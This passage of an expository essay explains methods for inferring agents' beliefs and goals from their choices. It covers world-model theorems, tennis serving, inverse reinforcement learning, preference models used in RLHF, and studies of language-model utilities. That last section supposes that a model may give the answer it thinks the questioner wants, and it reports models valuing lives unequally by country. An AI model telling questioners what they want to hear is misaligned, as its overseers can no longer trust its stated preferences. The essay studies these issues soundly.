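- raise its right arm, then try the door 20 times and have it open more than $k$ times

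Nothing the robot does, including raising an arm, affects how often the door opens. It can only choose the more likely alternative, so the arm it raises is a bet on the number of openings.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | right |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | right |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | left |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | left |

The observer starts with a low $k$ and raises it until the robot switches arms. A perfect robot switches at 7, the median number of openings. The observer subtracts a half from 7, divides by the number of attempts, and gets $6.5/20 = 0.325$, close to the true 0.35.

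An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. If its failure rate is 0.4, it can raise the wrong arm only when the worse alternative is at least 60% as likely as the better one. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate will be between 0.275 and 0.375.

In general, if the true probability is $p$ and the agent is competent at goals of depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

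$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with twenty attempts at the door has a depth of 41, because raising the arm takes one step and each attempt takes two, getting to the door and seeing what it does. For a perfect robot, the error is then at most 0.107, or 0.011 with 2,000 attempts. This limit shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, even if the failure rate is high. The policy of an agent that can handle very long tasks, however imperfectly, must therefore reflect the probabilities accurately.

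Rare events are an exception at any given depth, because an agent may bet as if they were impossible. With 20 attempts, a robot that thinks the door opens 3% of the time makes the same bets as one that thinks it never opens, because both consider zero openings likely enough to decide every bet.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that these goals need only two alternatives, rather than a long list. For example, the observer could ask the robot either to see the door open on one attempt or to see it stay shut on several attempts in a row. The chance that it opens on one attempt is 0.35, and the chance that it stays shut is 0.42 for two attempts and 0.27 for three. The robot will choose "shut twice" over "opens once", but "opens once" over "shut three times". From these two choices, the observer can infer that $p$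 is between 0.318 and 0.382.

#### Short-sighted agents

The repeated attempts serve the same purpose as Savage's coin tosses, which gave him a fine scale against which to compare an event. Without them, the observer may learn nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal it has to meet at the next step, but may be useless at longer ones, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. If such an agent wants to be in the garden at the next step and takes the left-hand path, that path is at least as likely to lead there as any other, but every path might lead there always, or almost never.

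#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities. Each agent wandered at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what it saw, and used the model to plan. The extraction procedure, a simpler relative of the one with the door, had access only to the agents' choices. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of experience:

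| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents gave better results, as expected. Deeper goals helped at first, but made almost no difference beyond a depth of about 200. This is probably because the table measures errors against the true environment, and the agents' own models were wrong in places after so little exploration. If so, the procedure had recovered most of what the agents believed by that depth, and most of the remaining error came from the agents' models. The procedure would then recover beliefs more accurately than the table shows.

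Every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the method still worked well on average. All the agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent built without one.

### Average performance, hidden states and causes

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain why the method tolerated these failures. It proves that an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities from an agent that does well only on average over the test goals, even if the agent randomises its choices. Cifuentes also allows randomised choices, but only if the failure rate is below one half. At one half, the robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, and the observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices.

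Nayebi's other results concern agents that can't see which state they are in. Here the observer tries to recover the agent's predictions, such as how likely a robot thinks it is to hear a bell if it walks forward twice. A simple bet for or against the bell can't distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9, because the robot will bet on the bell in both cases. So the observer lets it choose between a bet on the bell and a lottery with known odds, much as in Anscombe and Aumann's method. Suppose ten lotteries offer chances of winning of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A robot that gives the bell a probability of 0.72 will prefer the bet on the bell to the first seven lotteries and the other three lotteries to the bet, so the observer will estimate 0.7.

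With $K$ lotteries and an average failure rate of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average failure rate of 1%. Nayebi also proves that a competent agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite and confident bets. This holds only for bets in the test, since an agent doesn't need to track a difference that affects none of its tasks.

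Cifuentes extends the original theorem to hidden states in another way. In this version, even a robot that sees nothing must know how often the door opens, because the goals are about what the door really does. The robot can meet them by wandering at random until it happens to have tried the door 20 times, and it may never find out that it has succeeded. If the goals are instead about what the robot observes, a blind robot can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. Nayebi's version therefore seems closer to what we normally call the agent's beliefs.

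None of these methods generally reveals the agent's beliefs about cause and effect within a single moment. A transition model can predict that a patient with a fever today will probably be infectious tomorrow without specifying whether the fever causes the infection. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) recovers causal beliefs by keeping the goal fixed and changing the environment. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise in the new environment.

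Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to isolate a patient. Isolating an infected patient is worth 1, isolating a healthy one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the doctor isolates anyone who is more likely than not to be infected. The observer wants to know how well the doctor thinks a vaccine works. The doctor hears that a certain share of the patients on a ward are definitely infected and that the rest have had the vaccine. If the doctor starts isolating patients when this share passes 37.5%, then

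$$0.375 + 0.625\,q = 0.5,$$

and $q$, the probability the doctor gives to infection after the vaccine, is 0.2. The observer can use the same approach to learn whether the doctor thinks a drug that only suppresses fever would make infection less likely. If not, the doctor doesn't think that fever causes infection, even if they take a fever as a sign of it.

Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments, enough tests of this kind reveal the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with a very large set of changes, including changes to things it can't observe. It also covers only decisions that don't influence anything else that affects the agent's utility, such as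 isolating a patient, which doesn't affect whether they are already infected. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this last restriction.

### When the agent is mistaken

In all these theorems, the agent's world-model is connected to the truth because the agent does well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues say they want to recover the real transition probabilities, not the agent's subjective ones. They note that Savage's method can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random, which wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything. But in most of our examples, the observer wanted to know about beliefs that might be false.

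Suppose the robot thinks the door opens on 60% of attempts. It will raise its right arm until $k$ reaches 12, and the procedure will give an estimate of 0.575. When $k$ is 11, the robot is betting that the door will open at least 12 times. The actual probability of this is 2%, so the other bet would have succeeded 98% of the time. This robot is far from competent, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee. The estimate is badly wrong about how often the door opens, but it is close to the 60% that the robot believes.

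Richens and colleagues show how to justify the second interpretation. We can assume that the agent does well by its own world-model, allowing for some planning errors, rather than that it does well in reality. The proof still holds without changes, so the procedure recovers the agent's model with the same error bound. The observer needs only the agent's first moves, which is much less than the ranking of every act that Savage's method requires.

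However, the observer now has to know what the robot wants. A robot that succeeds at nearly every goal behaves as if it wanted to achieve them, which is all the original theorem requires. When a robot keeps failing, it may be wrong about the door or may want something else, and the observer can no longer use its success rate to tell which.

Small mistakes about the goal do little harm here. Suppose the robot knows the door opens 35% of the time but values winning with its right arm twice as much as winning with its left. With 20 attempts, it switches at 8 instead of 7, and the estimate rises from 0.325 to 0.375. With 200 attempts, the estimate rises only from 0.3475 to 0.3625. The more attempts there are, the more sharply the odds change around the switching point, so a fixed preference for one arm matters less. Offering Dana more tickets did not reduce the effect of a mistake in this way.

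But the problem returns if the preference grows with the number of openings. Suppose each additional opening doubles what winning is worth to the robot. It then bets exactly as if it had ordinary goals and thought the door opened with probability

$$\frac{2 \times 0.35}{2 \times 0.35 + 0.65} \approx 0.52.$$

More attempts make the observer more confident in this wrong number. Each attempt involves the same exchange between probability and utility as before. A machine built to follow instructions probably doesn't care how events turn out, apart from whether it wins a bet, but people often do.

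Even in the original version, it can be hard to establish that an agent is competent. The observer could watch the robot work, but after seeing it try the door many times, they could count the openings without any theorem. The method is more useful if the observer can easily question an agent about many goals without waiting for it to carry them out. Richens and colleagues suggest using it to extract knowledge from AI systems that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. The supervisors would then need some other reason to trust that the system is competent.

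Real agents may also be competent in only part of their environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent isn't competent at the relevant goals, a different world-model can explain the same policy. It proposes certifying the agent's model piece by piece, because general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain critical transitions. Felix, for example, had good evidence only about pressing the button.

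### Where tennis players serve

In professional sport, an observer can be fairly sure of the agent's goal. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether the best players serve in the way most likely to win. They used the Match Charting Project, an online database that records whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body.

Opponents can anticipate a player who always serves to the same place, so the standard theory predicts that players will vary their serves unpredictably. In equilibrium, every way of serving that a player uses must give the same chance of winning the game. If one gave a better chance, the player could gain by using it more. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They then calculated the best serves for each player by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the game through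 the possible scores. The calculated strategy would significantly increase the chance of winning for most of the elite servers. GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), a summary from the economists' own university, names Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic among the players who could gain by changing where they serve.

Suppose a tennis player at a certain score serves left and right equally often, and wins 80% of the games in which they serve left at that score but only 77% of those in which they serve right. If they only want to win, they seem to think the two directions are equally good, and they are wrong. An observer who assumed rational expectations would have to conclude that they like serving to the right enough to accept a lower chance of winning. This would be the same kind of mistake as concluding that Felix likes buttons, but in tennis it is easy to see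 that the conclusion is implausible.

The inference is still uncertain. The player may know the chances for every serve but be unable to work out the best plan for a whole game, so the fault would be in the planner rather than the world-model. They may also be protecting a sore shoulder or hiding a good serve for a more important game. And the calculated strategy is the best reply to how receivers play now, but receivers would presumably adjust if the servers changed. But these results show that strong incentives and years of practice, with thousands of repetitions, don't guarantee accurate beliefs or good planning.

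In an experiment reported in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), researchers recorded where college players intended to serve, measured how far their serves strayed, and calculated the best target for each player. The players' stated targets were too aggressive, but their serves were centred further in, much closer to the best targets. A researcher who only asked players where they were aiming would probably conclude that they underestimated the risk of missing, while one who only watched them serve would find little wrong with their judgement. Players may know more about their own accuracy than they can say. Alternatively, their technique may simply pull the ball inwards, making them look better informed than they are.

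### Whether the agent uses the extracted model

The college players' serves raise the question, for all these methods, of whether the agent itself holds the belief they recover. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a list that says which arm to raise for each $k$ from 0 to 20, with the switch at 7. The procedure will return 0.325, but the robot never estimates how often the door opens, and 0.325 doesn't appear anywhere in the robot. The list contains that knowledge because the engineer knew about the door.

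Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that a competent agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but say this doesn't show that the agent plans with a model or knows what the model contains. Their result is still stronger than the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They object that the earlier theorem shows only that the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, which could mean doing the same thing in every state.

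The distinction matters for an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because a machine can keep checking the world itself. Richens and colleagues take their theorem to show that every general agent must learn a world-model. They are right if a world-model is any information from which one could reconstruct the environment. Brooks could reply that this information may be spread through a large set of habits, without the machine having any part that it consults as a model.

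The observer can partly test whether an agent has a model or only a list of answers by using some goals to extract the model and others to check it. A robot with only a list of 21 answers cannot say whether the door is more likely to open once or stay shut three times, but a robot with an estimate of the door's probability can answer immediately. A longer list could include this question, but Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles all of them is very unlikely to be working from a list.

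Another test is to tell the robot about a change in its environment, for example that someone has oiled the door and it now opens 80% of the time. A robot that uses a model can revise one number and change all its bets accordingly, while a robot that uses a list would need new entries.

If the agent is a machine, the observer can also examine its internal workings. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the system and altered it. The system's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training, so it was evidently using the representation. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent with a good world-model may plan so badly that their procedure can't recover the model from its choices, although someone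 examining its internal workings might still find it.

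## Estimating beliefs and goals together

An agent's choices alone can't separate its goals from its beliefs if we allow every possible world-model and reward function. A method that estimates both therefore has to rule out some combinations in advance or use another kind of evidence, and its estimates depend heavily on which assumptions or evidence it adds.

### Looking for lunch

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people guess at each other's beliefs and desires in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one of their animations, a student leaves his office to find lunch and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus, but it isn't there that day. People who watched this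 concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

Turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, but it's less clear why he went to look. Suppose looking costs him 1 in effort whatever he finds. Let $p$ be his probability that the Mexican truck is there, and $D$ how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one. Looking is worthwhile if

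$$p \times D > 1.$$

He may be confident of finding food he likes slightly more, or he may think it's a long shot but love Mexican food.

Baker and colleagues built a computer model that makes this kind of inference. Before the student moves, the model assigns roughly equal prior probabilities to combinations from a limited range of beliefs and desires. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make his path likely. Baker and colleagues assume that he acts more or less rationally, that each step slightly lowers his utility, and that he notices whatever is in his line of sight.

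The limits of that range can greatly affect the answer. In our example, suppose the observer starts by considering every $p$ from 0 to 1 and every $D$ from 0 to 10 equally likely. After the student goes to look, the observer's average estimate of $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.60, and that of $D$ from 5 to 6.0. If the observer had allowed $D$ to be anything up to 100, the estimate of $p$ would have risen only to 0.52. An observer who thinks people may have very strong tastes therefore learns almost nothing about the student's beliefs from the walk.

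In the first experiment, 16 participants judged desires and beliefs in 73 animations. Baker and colleagues compared their average judgements with those of the full model, two versions with a part removed, and a simple rule based on the direction of movement. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
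| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement rule | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting people's judgements about desires. This is good evidence that people consider beliefs and desires together, although the movement rule predicted their judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model.

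In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the food carts and had to work out where the carts were from the route of someone who could see them. The full model's correlation with participants' answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 or less for the other models. If a person walks towards a cart, looks at it and turns away, we can learn something about the cart as well as the person.

Both experiments measure agreement with human judges, not whether the judges were right, because the student was an animated triangle with no real beliefs or desires to check against. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the first experiment's original 78 animations because no rational agent would have moved that way. Real people sometimes do, and the model would have to explain their mistakes as something else.

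### Ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models agents who may have false beliefs and may also give in to temptation, a common kind of irrational behaviour. In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so she could have had doughnuts sooner if she had wanted them all along.

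Discounting by delay can explain this. Suppose Alice divides the value of a meal that is $t$ steps away by $1+t$. Before discounting, the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnuts 6. At the start, the café is seven steps away and the doughnut shop on her route is five, so the café is worth 1.25 and the doughnuts 1. Once she is three steps from the café and one from the shop, the café is worth 2.5 and the doughnuts 3. She then switches to the doughnuts, which she did not predict at the start.

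But Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may have thought that the other made better doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues allows for all these explanations at once. It gives each agent a set of beliefs, a utility for each restaurant, a discount rate and a level of random error. It also specifies whether the agent foresees its own changes of mind. Each of these has an independent prior, uniform within fixed limits.

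Evans and colleagues tested the model against people's explanations. When 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and usually preferred the café, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another 31 participants saw Alice's route without this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and those explanations also scored higher under the model. Temptation scored lower because it explains the route only if the café's advantage over the doughnuts falls within a narrow range.

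In a third experiment, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking a long detour around the doughnut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. Evans and colleagues count this as a majority, but their margin of error was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Still, many of them concluded that the agent preferred the option it chose less often.

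The observer now has to distinguish a mistaken world-model from a planner that handles delay badly. Adding possible biases makes the account of Alice more realistic, but also gives the observer more ways to explain the same walk. Evans and colleagues keep the number of explanations manageable by considering only a few biases and a few restaurants. One priority they name for later work is finding a standard other than human judgement for assessing such methods.

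### Learning the beliefs first

When researchers can temporarily set an agent's goals, they can estimate its beliefs first. The system in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* learns what people think a set of controls does from their attempts at tasks with known goals, then infers what they want in other tasks.

To infer what an agent believes its actions do, an observer needs to see it pursue more than one known goal. If the observer has only seen a user steer towards one target, it can explain any button press by supposing that the user thinks the button leads straight there. If the user presses the same button when steering towards a second target, the user would also have to think it leads straight to that one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* tested this on a grid of 49 squares, using simulated users whose controls were scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. The estimates of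 the users' beliefs improved as the number of known targets increased.

The paper also tests the assumption that the user expects each button to do something that one of the buttons really does. This assumption helped when the buttons were scrambled in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling differed from place to place.

The study also tested a method that learned the simulated users' rewards and beliefs together, without any known goals. This method did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. So knowing the goals of some tasks made a large difference, even though the users behaved as the observer assumed, apart from some random error.

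Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. They crashed often. Given where they were trying to land, the system inferred that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. It then replaced each of their actions with one that had the effect they seemed to expect. With this help, they crashed less and landed successfully more often. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without it.

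These are good results for a system meant to help people, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. Players may know how fast the game is but react too slowly to control it, and an observer who attributes every error to false beliefs will then conclude that they expect a slower game. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* similarly mentions that people may know the real rules but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Either a shared misunderstanding or a human limit on reaction time would explain why each player's data led to the same estimated game as the pooled data from earlier players.

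### Animals that may misjudge the odds

Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes during a task so that they can look for those beliefs in its brain. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) describe a method for estimating an animal's world-model and rewards together. They demonstrate it on a simulated animal that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a colour on each box is an unreliable clue to whether it contains food. Food gives a reward of 1, pressing the button to open a box subtracts 0.3, and each step between locations subtracts 0.2. The animal can also rest in the middle for a small reward.

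At each step, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 if the box is empty and disappears with probability 0.05 if it is full, but the simulated animal thinks these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If the animal has just emptied the box, the probability of food there three steps later is 0.37, but the animal thinks it is 0.44, so it may come back too soon.

An animal might also come back soon because it doesn't mind the walk or the button. To distinguish these explanations, the observer needs to see it choose after different waits and colours. If it doesn't mind pressing, it will press at a lower probability of food, regardless of why it thinks food is likely. If it thinks the box refills quickly, its confidence that food is available will rise faster as it waits. Wu and colleagues report that their method recovered the simulated animal's world-model and rewards.

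The observer has to assume that the animal knows how the task works and is wrong only about some of the numbers. For example, the observer assumes the animal knows that food comes and goes independently of what it does, and that the colours are evidence. The observer also assumes that the animal updates its beliefs correctly and plans well. A real animal might think that the food comes back because it pressed the button. No setting of those numbers could represent that belief, but the method would still return the numbers that fit the animal's behaviour best.

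*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extended the method to tasks with continuous movement, again recovering rewards and beliefs from a simulated agent. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) also looked for the estimated beliefs in neural activity, though not yet in a real brain. The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow and his colleagues trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found the activity that carried them. This activity is valuable evidence because the researchers hadn't used it to infer the beliefs.

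Nicoletti and Celani (2026) worked with real animals but tried to infer less. In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, they reconstruct how an agent makes decisions without knowing its environment or internal workings. They applied their method to rats weighing evidence and to mice making decisions in changing conditions. Their model has a set of internal states that change with what the animal senses and determine what it does. Such a model can describe behaviour well without dividing it into beliefs and goals, so it avoids the problem that different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. But because it doesn't separate them, we can't use it to determine whether a mouse that keeps returning to a poor spot is misinformed or likes it there.

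### Assuming that the agent is roughly right

Rational expectations is an all-or-nothing assumption. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with one that can be stronger or weaker. They look for the rewards and transition beliefs $\hat p$ that maximise the average of

$$\log \pi(a|s) + \lambda \log \hat p(s'|s,a)$$

over the recorded steps. The first term is high if the agent's supposed rewards and beliefs make its actions likely. The second is high if its supposed beliefs would have predicted what actually happened next. The number $\lambda$ says how strongly the observer expects the agent to be right about its environment.

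They tried three values of $\lambda$ on an agent crossing a grid of 25 squares to reach a corner. At 0.001, little kept the inferred beliefs realistic, and the method explained the agent's route partly by optimism. It inferred that the agent expected to make impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and it spread the reward over squares far from the corner. At 0.5 and 10, it placed most of the reward near the corner and inferred that the agent expected fewer impossible moves.

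The agent on the grid knew where its moves led, so a stronger assumption of accuracy was bound to help. Felix, in his first few days with a disconnected button, thinks pressing it leads to a warm room with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.2. If his rewards can be anything, the first term can be equally high for any transition beliefs. Even a tiny $\lambda$ then makes the observer settle on 0.2 and wrongly conclude that Felix likes pressing the button. On the grid, the reward depended only on the agent's square, which limited how far the reward could compensate for false beliefs, so the size of $\lambda$ mattered.

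Wei and colleagues accept that their prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent". Their main aim was to train machines that copy an expert well. In simulations of running, hopping and walking bodies, their two algorithms outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings. This shows success at imitation, but it doesn't measure how accurately the method recovers false beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to find suitable priors for people who are biased or make mistakes.

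### Preferences between unfinished sequences

An observer can show people short clips of a machine's behaviour and ask which they prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead of watching what the people themselves do. Researchers commonly assume that people prefer the clip with the larger partial return, the total reward of the steps shown.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another, a car that was about to crash steers away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the larger partial return because it includes no collision, but most of us would prefer the second because we also consider what would happen after the clip ends.

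Knox and colleagues suggest that people compare clips of behaviour by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. They tested this on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van after learning the task's rules and rewards. Their model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but their model also learned good behaviour from fewer comparisons.

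To apply this model, the observer has to calculate the best behaviour, and normally uses the real environment to do so. The result is wrong if the person has a different environment in mind. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, someone wrongly expects a robot that leaves the grid on the left to reappear near the treasure.

#### Adding what the person expects

Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip a score that they call the bootstrapped return. For a clip of $T$ steps, the score is

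$$r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) + V(s_T).$$

The $r$ terms are the rewards for the steps shown in the clip. $V(s_T)$ is the reward the person expects after the clip's final state, $s_T$, and this expectation may be inaccurate. The observer estimates both $r$ and $V$ from the person's preferences.

For example, suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the treasure. In clip A it takes one step to the left edge, and in clip B it takes one step towards the middle. The person thinks the treasure is one more step away after A and four more after B, so A scores $-1-1=-2$ and B scores $-1-4=-5$. Under the usual formula for noisy choices, the person prefers A 95% of the time. An observer who counts only the steps shown will conclude that moving left is worth 3 points more than moving towards the middle.

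Now the observer shows two clips that both end at the left edge. In the first, the robot spends two steps at the edge, and in the second it spends them on nearby squares. The person expects the same thing to happen after both clips, so this expectation doesn't affect which one they prefer. They are indifferent, because the rewards in each clip total −2. They would prefer the first clip if the edge were rewarding in itself, so the observer can conclude that the appeal of clip A came from what the person expected to follow it.

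Comparing clips that start in different states also helps to rule out reward shaping. In a deterministic world, shaping adds $h(s_T)-h(s_0)$ to a clip's total reward. Lowering $V$ by $h$ cancels the $h(s_T)$ term but leaves $-h(s_0)$. This remaining term is the same for any two clips with the same starting state, so only comparisons between clips with different starting states can detect it.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The person's preferences over complete futures must follow some reward function, and the person must judge every clip by imagining it continued in the same way. The imagined continuation may be wrong, but the distant future must not depend on where a clip ends. Every reward function that fits the person's preferences between clips then also gives the right preferences over complete futures.

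They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought it could leave on one side and come back on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, although they often preferred different clips. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the best square is worth 1 and the worst 0. Knox's participants judged 40 to 50 pairs each, so 15,000 comparisons would take at least 300 people. Showing clips that ended in the same place made learning faster, especially when what happened after the clip mattered a lot.

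#### What the separation leaves out

The method recovers the person's goals without recovering their world-model. Someone may give the left edge a high value because they think the grid wraps around, or because they think there is a hidden tunnel. $V$ is the same in both cases. A system can reach the treasure without distinguishing these beliefs, but it has to distinguish them to correct the person's mistake.

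The model also assumes that people judge clips in a particular way. If they use only the rewards shown, the model still works, because $V$ can be zero everywhere. But if they compare each clip with what they think is the best behaviour, as Knox and colleagues propose, and are wrong about the environment, none of the three models is sure to recover their goals. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the state where a clip starts, since people may care how much things improved. That seems sensible, but the extra term could absorb $-h(s_0)$, and the observer could then no longer rule out shaping.

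A clip can also change what the viewer expects. In the experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had watched a self-driving car crash became more cautious about it. If the clips have this effect, $V$ will change while the observer is estimating it. Marklund and Van Roy mention this as a possible extension. They also note that their method requires the person to see, at least partly, whether the robot is achieving the person's goals.

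### Asking people what they believe

The most direct way to find out what someone expects is to ask them. In his 2004 article, Manski argued that economists should do this far more often. Many economists distrusted what people say and preferred to study only what they do, so they had to assume what their subjects believed. Manski recommended asking for probabilities as percentages, because people may describe the same probability in different words, such as "quite likely" and "possible".

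Asking Felix a few questions would replace most of the assumptions. Suppose the observer knows that Felix doesn't care about the button itself and discounts by 0.9. Suppose also that Felix says the room will be warm with probability 0.8 if he presses the button and 0.2 if he doesn't. His choices then imply that a warm day is worth 10 more to him than a cold one. The observer doesn't have to assume that Felix is right about the heater.

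Koşar and O'Dea's review describes how economists now build people's stated beliefs into their models. Miller and colleagues did this in a study of contraception in Mozambique. Their model came close to predicting how women's intentions changed when they learned the actual risk of pregnancy, which suggests the women's stated beliefs were more than guesses.

Stated beliefs can still be inaccurate. People round their answers, and some say "50%" when they have no idea. If Felix says 0.7 instead of 0.8, the observer will infer that a warm day is worth 12 instead of 10. The observer can allow for such errors by treating an answer as a noisy measurement of the belief, but must then make assumptions about the noise. It is harder to correct for people who don't know what they rely on, like the tennis players whose serves were better judged than their stated targets.

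Paying people for accurate answers doesn't fully solve this. Suppose we ask Dana how likely she is to be sick next month. If she answers $q$, we fine her $100(1-q)^2$ dollars if she is sick and $100q^2$ dollars if she is well. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her best answer is her actual probability. But if she thinks the chance is $p$ and a dollar is worth $k$ times as much to her when she is sick, her best answer is

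$$q = \frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $k=3$, she should answer 0.75, the same wrong number we got from her choices between tickets. If we don't pay her for her answer, she has less reason to think carefully, but also no reason to shift her answer this way.

Neither asking people what they believe nor assuming that their beliefs are correct gives the observer certainty. But a stated belief is at least evidence about that particular person, and the observer can check whether it predicts what the person does after learning something new.

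### Language models

Observers can ask a language model thousands of questions about its beliefs and preferences, starting a fresh conversation each time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes, each described in a line of text, and fitted a single set of utilities to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models. The fitted utilities implied that some models valued human lives in some countries more than in others.

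It isn't clear how much the model's stated preferences reflect its goals. A one-line description of an outcome leaves the model to fill in the rest. If it prefers saving a life in one country to saving a life in another, it may value the people differently, or it may expect one of the deaths to leave more children without support. It may also ignore the outcomes and give the answer it thinks the questioner wants. If the model had real responsibility for someone, it would behave differently depending on which explanation was true.

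One test in *Utility Engineering* bears on the models' beliefs. It compares the utility of an uncertain event with the utilities of the more specific ways it could happen, without giving the model any probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average of the utilities of each possible Democratic winner, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to win if a Democrat does. Larger models came closer to this pattern.

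We could use Jeffrey's averaging rule to infer a model's beliefs. Suppose only two Democrats could win an election, and the model assigns a utility of 1 to the first winning, 0 to the second winning, and 0.7 to a Democratic victory. Then it should assign a 70% probability to the first winning, given that a Democrat wins. We can compare this with the probability the model states when asked. Agreement would support both numbers, though not conclusively, because Bolker's result allows other probabilities to fit the same preferences.

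The investment test in *Revealed Rationality* supports different conclusions about a model's beliefs depending on whether the model accepts the tester's description of the options. To check whether it does, we could ask the model to predict the consequences of each option before it chooses, then change one of those consequences and see whether its choice changes.

For the choice between two lives, we could tell the model that neither person has dependants. If it then becomes indifferent, its earlier preference probably came from the consequences it expected. If the preference remains, that explanation becomes less likely, but the model may still not believe that anyone's life depends on its answer.

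## Goals defined on things that exist only in the agent's model

An observer could know everything an agent believes and still not know what its goals are about. People care about things they can't observe directly, such as whether their friends like them, whether their children are happy and whether distant strangers have enough to eat. A father sees his daughter smile and infers that she is happy. Her happiness is a latent variable in his world-model, meaning one he can't observe directly. To help him get what he wants, we have to know what this variable corresponds to outside his model, and it may not correspond to anything.

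### The pointers problem

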